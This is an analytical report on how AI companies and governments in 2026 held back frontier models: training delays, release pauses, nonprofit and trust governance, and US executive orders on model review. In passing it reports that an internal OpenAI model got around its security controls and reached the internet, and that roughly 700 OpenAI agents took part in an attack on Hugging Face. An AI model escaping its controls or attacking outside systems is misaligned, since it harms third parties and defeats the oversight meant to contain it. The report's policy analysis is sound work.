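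Anthropic gave up two months of ordinary sales of its best model, losing an unknown amount of revenue. It probably lost little of its lead. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, although the practical gain in finding them was unclear. OpenAI did not report a model that might be Critical in cybersecurity until August. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, even a selfish leader uses its lead to improve safety when it knows how far ahead it is, and a two-month wait fits that prediction well.

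Anyone could check that the model was not on general sale, and Epoch AI's review partly supports Anthropic's stated reason. But the restriction also advertised the model's power, brought Anthropic closer to the organisations it selected, and spared it blame for attacks. It also ended at a convenient time. The Decoder reported that Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June, around the time it released Fable 5. This timing only suggests a commercial motive, because the company also needed time to build the safeguards.

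### The delay of November 2026

The listing on 19 November raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

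The pause on general releases is a separate measure with no end date, although some headlines described this one as a delayed release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's reason, that the filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. As a further experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

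*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's assessment from before the training delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead.

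The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, arrived at a far smaller number. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the group's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. It estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, the median over a wide range of possible outcomes, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Pretraining stops for six weeks, but the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

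The two figures measure different things. Amodei is talking about Anthropic's place in a commercial race, and Lifland about how much time the public gains. But Lifland's point also means that Anthropic loses less ground, since a company that keeps up its research does not fall a full six weeks behind. Unless Amodei extends the delay, Anthropic could lose at most six weeks, and it may lose much less. However, each lost week now means more lost progress than it used to. Ortutay reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

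The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The delay can exceed 14 days because the wait applies again to each new model, but it stays small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait that Amodei recommends for the whole industry would delay superintelligence by only about four months, well short of the year or two he hopes for.

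The most lasting sacrifice may be staff time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. At an invented figure of $2 million a year each, 150 people would cost $300 million a year, less than half a per cent of what the listing raised. The loss of their work matters more, because most of them came from the teams that build and run the models.

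Outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases a model, but not whether it had a training run ready in November. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the following weeks refining the results anyway. Evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. They could settle this if Anthropic showed them how it had planned to use its computers before it decided on the delay. For now, the evidence for a real delay is mostly Amodei's word, though an employee would have good reason to expose such a public claim if it were false.

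Anthropic also had something to gain. Nolan describes prominent safety researchers breaking with the company, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and a coalition that had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A delay might placate some of these critics and help the company keep worried employees. Better security for the weights also protects the company's most valuable property, so Anthropic would have wanted some of it even if it had no concern for the public.

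The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day. This is weak evidence that investors expected the decision to cost little, because unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

### OpenAI and Google

In August, OpenAI paused training while Anthropic continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said on 14 August that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed its two-week training pause. Together with the longer hold on its largest run, the pause directly delayed OpenAI's progress by a few weeks.

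OpenAI also took on the running cost of a new monitoring system, which it estimates uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Over a year this could cost more than the pause did, although the system also protects OpenAI from another embarrassment like the Hugging Face breach. Outsiders could not confirm how much work had stopped. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had already left. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the company's effort legitimate but told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without it.

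According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its security controls and reached the internet. The company has also restricted who can use the strongest hacking tools in Astra, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's proposals go further than its actions. On the day of Amodei's announcement, its *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not train models that predict better than an agreed level until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as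 a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would help but that companies could game it. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. OpenAI loses nothing by proposing common limits until its rivals accept them, and such proposals are what the race models would predict from a company that dislikes the race but won't leave it unless others do too.

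Axios reported in August that all the frontier AI companies had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Google's release schedule shows no slowdown. The testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that the model, launched on 18 November, was Google's fourth in seven weeks. Frequent releases don't prove careless testing, but they don't support the idea that Google has sacrificed any competitive advantage for safety.

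### Moonshot's missing data

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 of the 57.5 points it would have gained, or about a sixth.

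This sacrifice lasts for the life of the model. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and a company cannot recall a model or add filters to it once people have downloaded it. Leaving out dangerous data is one of the few precautions that still work after that, though a skilled user may be able to train the missing skills back in. Only Moonshot can check how well the model would have performed with the data included, although anyone can test the published version.

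The commercial cost looks small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December Moonshot's model ranked first among models with public weights on an Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot may also have reassured customers and governments that would otherwise avoid a Chinese model with strong hacking skills. Even so, the case counts slightly against the race model, in which teams that are behind have the least reason to be careful.

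### Racing to the top

Amodei calls his theory of why a company would do such things the "Race to the Top". A company that adopts a responsible practice attracts employees, customers and good press, so its rivals copy the practice to avoid losing them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies become much more interested in the practices after hearing this from a few candidates. In the terms of Askell and colleagues, these rewards raise a company's payoff from being careful when its rivals are not, so it needs less trust in them before it cooperates.

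Amodei says the theory works best for the leading company, which can pull the others along with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this acceleration his main objection. He argues that Anthropic's lead pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner as well as to copy its precautions, which he considers woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this but thinks it works less well from there.

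Another argument for leading is that someone else would do it worse. Roger Dearnaley, a second commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with rough odds: if AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly and 60 per cent when a rival does, Anthropic would be wrong to stop alone. Each company can sincerely believe that it is the careful one, but this fear of a rival's success is the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and it leads all the teams to take more risks.

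The record partly supports Amodei's theory. Eleven other developers have published safety frameworks since Anthropic wrote the first, though governments also pressed them to. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause, so the practices that spread most easily seem to be those that require companies to give up little. Anthropic talks the most about setting an example, but another company made the first long training pause of 2026. Lifland doubts that setting an example is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would require a slowdown of many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore an international agreement.

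### What to watch in 2027

Companies can afford restraint while they lead, so the best evidence will come when waiting means falling behind.

| Event | Would suggest real restraint | Would suggest brief or convenient restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining run, due in January | Anthropic publishes the standard it set itself and waits longer if it falls short | The run starts on schedule with no evidence of better security or alignment |
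| Anthropic's pause on general releases | It lasts after a rival overtakes Fable 5.2, and ends when outside testers find the filters much stronger | It ends soon after a rival's launch, without an outside test |
| The 14-day wait | Evaluators confirm it for every frontier model, and Anthropic extends it towards 60 days | Anthropic makes exceptions for its strongest models or quietly ends the experiment |
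| The staff transfers | Most of the employees are still doing safety work in late 2027 | They return to building models when the next large run begins |
| Rivals' response | OpenAI or Google adopts a similar wait before any law requires it | Rivals use the time to catch up, and Anthropic cites them when it speeds up again |
| Moonshot's next model | Moonshot leaves out the data again, even if a competitor's model sells better with it | Moonshot restores the data once a competitor gains from including it |

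A new federal law could undermine several of these tests, because when the law requires a company to wait, its waiting is not evidence of what it would have done voluntarily. The most informative case would be Anthropic holding back a finished model while a rival sells a better one and no law requires either company to wait.

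## Nonprofit control and its alternatives: the corporate and legal record

Anthropic and OpenAI held back in 2026 because their executives decided to, and executives can change their minds. A charter can restrain a company more firmly, by capping what investors earn or by letting people with no financial stake choose the directors. The third prediction about companies is that they will loosen or drop such limits as they need more capital. OpenAI has the longest record, because it has kept a charity in formal charge of a business since 2019.

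### OpenAI under a profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In March 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit to raise money for computing power. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

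Under a 100-fold cap, an investor who put in $1 billion could take out at most $100 billion. If the stake would have been worth $300 billion without the cap, the nonprofit would receive the other $200 billion. The cap therefore cost OpenAI's investors nothing unless their stakes grew more than 100-fold.

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

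Nobody disputed that OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without its staff. The staff had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Many also thought the board had treated Altman unfairly and failed to explain itself. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about product safety. The episode therefore doesn't show how staff would react if a board tried to stop a dangerous model and gave its reasons.

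### The plan to end nonprofit control

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure and lift its cap on their returns within two years. In December it announced that its business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The corporation would control the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science", as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead the next large round, worth up to $40 billion, but could cut it by as much as half if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

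OpenAI also had to satisfy two state attorneys general. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review on 9 October 2024, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates, was also examining the plan. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here all of humanity. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI conceded the main point by announcing that the nonprofit would keep control, though it later wrote in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition "advances serious misconceptions".

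The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The department had an interest in crediting its own office, but OpenAI's announcement also cited its talks with them. OpenAI was also under pressure from Elon Musk's lawsuit, which threatened the plan.

### What changed in October 2025

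OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The table compares it with the original structure and the abandoned plan.

| | From 2019 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the directors of the business** | The nonprofit's board ran it directly and chose its own successors | Shareholders, with no controlling role for the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board, through special Class N shares |
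| **Who receives the profits** | Investors and staff up to a cap, then the nonprofit | Shareholders without a cap, including the nonprofit | Shareholders without a cap, including the nonprofit |
| **Who can halt a release** | The nonprofit's board, from September 2024 through its safety committee | The directors of the business | The nonprofit's safety committee |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, started with about 26 per cent of the company, a stake that CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put at $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation can also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In most scenarios, a quarter of the company is worth more than what the nonprofit would have received above a 100-fold cap. The public loses most if OpenAI comes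 to own a large part of the world economy, the outcome the cap was designed for.

The Foundation's share also shrinks when OpenAI issues new stock. According to investingLive (2026), OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, the largest private fundraising on record. If the new shares diluted every holder equally, the Foundation's stake fell from 26 per cent to about 22 per cent, worth about $190 billion. The Foundation kept its power to appoint directors, because that power comes from the Class N shares, not the size of its stake.

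The nonprofit's board can no longer decide alone when OpenAI has built AGI, because an expert panel must now verify the decision. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel does so or until 2030, whichever comes first.

The attorneys general made the safety terms stricter than ordinary public benefit law. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or stop a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings but cannot be a director. The company must also report publicly every year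 on its progress towards the mission.

The protections have gaps. The agreement calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but not its power to remove them, so other shareholders may be able to remove directors too. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, but this requirement does not let the state block the change. The Foundation's board, nearly all of whose members also sit on the company's board, can give up the Foundation's Class N shares whenever it chooses.

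### Does the nonprofit still constrain the company?

The best evidence that nonprofit control constrains OpenAI came from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. He did not give enough detail to show whether the delays cost OpenAI anything. Still, his testimony weakens the claim of Weissman, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business.

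The opposing case rests largely on how OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that on 27 June OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity by AI agents to a test of the company's models, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The company has not disclosed whether the safety committee heard about any of the earlier warnings.

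The committee consists of part-time directors and has no publicly known staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The agreement also gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director, in addition to Kolter, who serves only on the nonprofit's board. In September OpenAI had not named one. The two directors it added in July sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

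Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring from the start, checked 20 of the terms. It found that OpenAI had complied with five, presumed it had complied with eight, and identified possible breaches of three. The other four were incomplete, uncertain or not yet due. The group confirmed so few partly because OpenAI publishes little.

The two cases are compatible. A committee that reviews finished models can delay their release, but the July breach happened during testing, so a final review would have come too late to prevent it. The agreement covers development as well as deployment, so the committee had the authority to act earlier, but it may have lacked the staff or information. No one has tested whether the committee could refuse a release outright. Staff and investors put up with short delays, but a refusal would threaten far more money than Altman's dismissal did.

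### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, accused Altman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

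On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors in Oakland found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was advisory, but *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. The jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict does not vindicate the restructuring.

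Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, though the judge suggested he would struggle to win. He had not overturned the verdict by late November, when 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, described the case as a loss for him. His companies' separate suit against OpenAI, due before a jury in Texas in March 2027, concerns competition between chatbots.

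OpenAI's defence is more directly relevant to the third prediction than the verdict is. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind. That explanation is convenient for a defendant, but the terms investors had set in 2024 and 2025 support it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation in which a special Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect some of the directors. It never capped its investors' profits or put a charity in charge. The Trust is designed to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it made the market-failure argument that ordinary shareholder control serves the public less well as a company's externalities grow. Public benefit status allows directors to consider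 outsiders' interests, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. The Trust adds an elector whose own purpose includes the public's interest.

Funding was supposed to increase the Trust's power, the reverse of the third prediction. Under the charter, the Trust would gain the right to choose three of five directors eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. It gained that right in November 2024. The Trust used its rights slowly. Its choice of a first director was planned for September 2023 but became public only in May 2024. Its appointees first formed a majority in 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, would join the board, which by then had seven members.

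By October 2026, the directors chosen by the Trust no longer held a majority, because one of the Trust's four seats was vacant (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so he has the deciding vote until the Trust fills the seat.

It is hard to tell how easily shareholders could weaken the Trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post from AI Lab Watch, found that under the charter of the time, changing the Trust's rights took 75 per cent of shareholders' votes, or separate majorities of the founders, the earliest investors and the later ones. These thresholds rose from November 2025, the first to 85 per cent. Three-quarters of the directors also had to agree, so the Trust could block a change to the charter if it had chosen three of five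 directors.

But the trust agreement is secret. Anthropic has said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Loops found no provision for this in the amended charter and inferred that the agreement must contain one.

The stock market listing further changed Anthropic's governance. Under the filing of 26 October 2026, the seven founders share 50.1 per cent of the general vote, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They can elect three directors and the Trust can elect four, one of whom is a "designated" director. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) describes a new check that applies if the Trust fills the designated seat or dismisses its holder without cause. The board's nominating committee can refuse the decision and send it to a vote of the employees. The founders' allies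 on the board might therefore be able to contest an appointment the Trust needs for its majority.

The Trust's visible work has mainly been choosing directors and new trustees, such as former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, who joined in July 2026. Anthropic's safety policy also gives it powers over outside reviews. It has not publicly stopped a release or dismissed a director. Anthropic said at the outset that it expected the Trust to stay out of ordinary business and concentrate on extreme events, so this record could mean that the trustees are patient or weak.

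### xAI drops its public benefit status

Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up benefit status, a modest commitment that OpenAI and Anthropic both kept. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit company. CNBC later found in state records that xAI had ended this status by 9 May 2024, about ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI did not announce this. It raised $6 billion that month, which fits the third prediction, but there is no sign that investors asked for the change. They had little reason to, because benefit status only obliges directors to consider the public and does not cap anyone's profits.

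### Did the money come first?

The table sets the main funding events beside the changes in governance.

| Date | Funding | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI | OpenAI creates a capped-profit company under its nonprofit |
| May 2023 | Anthropic raises $450 million | Anthropic creates the Trust's special share |
| November 2023 | OpenAI staff prepare to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion | The board dismisses Altman, who returns within days |
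| May 2024 | xAI raises $6 billion | xAI ends its benefit status |
| October to December 2024 | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, repayable if it does not restructure | OpenAI plans to end nonprofit control |
| November 2024 | Anthropic has passed $6 billion in total funding | The Trust gains the right to choose most directors |
| March to May 2025 | OpenAI agrees a $40 billion round, partly conditional on restructuring | OpenAI says the nonprofit will keep control |
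| October 2025 | OpenAI meets that condition | OpenAI lifts the profit cap; the nonprofit appoints directors through Class N shares |
| March 2026 | OpenAI raises $122 billion | No change announced |
| November 2026 | Anthropic lists its shares | Founders gain 50.1 per cent of votes; staff can get a say on one Trust director |

The prediction fits the history of the profit cap. OpenAI adopted the cap as a compromise to attract capital, then removed it when investors made much larger sums conditional on its removal. The need for capital thus pushed OpenAI from no private profit to limited profit and then to unlimited profit.

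Control has proved more durable. Five months after confirming that a nonprofit would choose its directors, OpenAI completed its record fundraising. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to balance profit with public benefit could lead some investors to discount its shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company still expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a concurrent private share sale. The founders, who did not supply this money, received most of the power that ordinary shareholders lack.

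Pressure from investors appears to erode limits on their returns much faster than it removes other people's right to choose directors. Investors may tolerate that right only because nobody has yet used it at great cost to them. The prediction would regain support if a board or trust blocked a valuable model and investors then forced the board or trust to reverse its decision.

A stock market listing could provide such a test at OpenAI. The company announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for one, but told Axios that "it may be a while" (*OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*, 2026). By September, reports suggested it would list in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end nonprofit control. California's terms require the Foundation's written approval before OpenAI creates new shares that vote on directors, so the Foundation would have to help end its own control.

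### The attorneys general as a test of government

Two elected officials helped keep the nonprofit in control of OpenAI and obtained a duty to decide safety questions without regard to shareholders' interests. By Olson's logic, the public should have lost this dispute, because one rich company badly wanted to change its structure, while the interest in stopping it was spread across all of humanity. An office captured by OpenAI would probably have approved the company's first plan. The result therefore counts against a strong version of the government-failure lens, in which officials reliably give powerful firms what they want.

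The outcome fits the weaker version, Peltzman's, fairly well. OpenAI got uncapped profits and unrestricted fundraising, and the public got seats, notices and a committee. Some terms also served the states themselves. The first item in the California agreement keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state, and the preamble praises the company's jobs and tax revenue, none of which makes a model safer. In Delaware, which earns much of its income from incorporating companies, the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) celebrated the deal for reinforcing the state's position "at the forefront of corporate governance". This mildly supports the prediction that officials will use safety powers for other ends. The support would be stronger if either state had traded away a safety term for such benefits, but nothing public suggests that.

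The attorneys general also had advantages that most AI regulators lack. Charity law already required them to represent the beneficiaries, which partly made up for the public's difficulty in organising. OpenAI needed their consent to a single transaction, and they could go to court to block it. They did not need to know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and Delaware hired a financial adviser to analyse the deal. Their success is good evidence that an old law that gives officials a clear veto can restrain an AI company, but weaker evidence that governments can write and enforce new rules for AI.

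Wolf would expect the attorneys general to fail at enforcement, because it earns politicians little credit. California's terms provide for meetings with senior company staff every quarter and with nonprofit directors twice a year, but the discussions are secret. It is easier to check whether the second nonprofit-only director has been appointed. That requirement has a fixed deadline and involves no technical judgement, so an attorney general's office would have little excuse for not objecting if the deadline were missed.

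## US federal orders and the testing institute

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce an old law against OpenAI, but the federal government had no law written for frontier AI. Two presidents therefore made policy by executive order, which needs no vote in Congress. In less than three years, they set up one scheme for checking powerful AI models, scrapped it and set up another. A small testing institute in the Commerce Department survived both changes under three names. Its history is the best evidence on the seventh prediction, that agencies overseeing AI will lack staff, independence and public output.

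### Biden's order and its repeal

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their voluntary commitments to the White House. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defence, to require companies to report on their most powerful models. Developers had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how they guarded them, and share their red-team test results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on these tests, and until it did, the reports had to cover biological weapons, the exploitation of software flaws, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and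 models that could copy themselves.

The duty applied at first to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. The drafters evidently thought that a much smaller model could be dangerous if it specialised in biology. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about 12 days and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes.

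The reporting rule required companies to give the government their safety test results, but it did not require their models to pass the tests. A developer could have reported that its model helped novices make a pathogen and released the model the next day without breaking the rule. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety frameworks were stricter on paper, because both set conditions for withholding a model.

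Donald Trump campaigned on a promise to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" (quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress). He kept the promise on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, with an order that revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, most of them unrelated to AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI national policy. It required officials to undo anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with this aim, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

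The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It also kept the government testing frontier models for national security risks, with the companies' cooperation. The repeal therefore ended the duty to report, but the tests, which had always been voluntary, continued.

### The order of June 2026

The second scheme began with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability made news in April 2026. By May the White House had drafted an order on reviewing such models. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon.

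Trump did not sign the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI, spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Semafor's sources said the three men had persuaded the White House to call off the signing, with help from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. OpenAI had supported the order.

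He signed it 12 days later, on 2 June, and the lobbying had changed little of the text. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the order as nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. In the clearest concession, the signed order asks companies for up to 30 days of early access to their models, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, called this a minor win for the technology industry and noted that many provisions the industry had complained about were still there. The change might matter more to a company with a three-month lead, since a 90-day wait could have used up the whole lead.

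Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three steps. First, security officials develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Finally, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the developer and the government choose those partners together. The 30-day limit applies to the partners' access, not the public launch, so ordinary customers could wait longer. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

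The table sets the two orders beside the accord that six companies signed in September 2026.

| | Order 14110, October 2023 | Order 14409, June 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biology | Those above a classified level of hacking ability | The signatories' frontier models |
| **Dangers named** | Biological weapons, hacking, influence over events, self-replication | Hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, misalignment |
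| **The company's part** | Must report training plans, security and test results | May offer early access for up to 30 days | Promises internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| **Penalty for refusing** | Possible prosecution under the Defense Production Act | None in the text | None |
| **What the public can read** | The order and its thresholds, but not the companies' reports | The order, but not the threshold or the review procedure | The accord |

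The later order's threshold is better in one respect, because a test of hacking ability measures the danger itself. Computing power, which the 2023 order used, is a crude guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. But hardly anyone can check the new threshold, a drawback the 2023 one didn't have. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that officials could widen or narrow the scope of the review without telling the public.

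Order 14409 also covers far less. Its review deals only with hacking, although Anthropic and OpenAI had been treating some of their models as possible aids to biological weapons for about a year. The order selects individual models for review, although the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had urged the White House in May to select developers instead. ARI argued in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) that a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and on how much computing power it uses.

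The word "voluntary" also needs some qualification. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use three days after Fable's launch. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It held the broad launch until the administration approved it in July. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name. That goes a little far, since no law obliged OpenAI to wait those weeks, but a company that had just seen Anthropic's models taken out of public use would think hard before refusing a request.

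### The unpublished framework

Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to design the review procedure, and they met the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed only that it was final and that industry partners would meet to discuss it the next day. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

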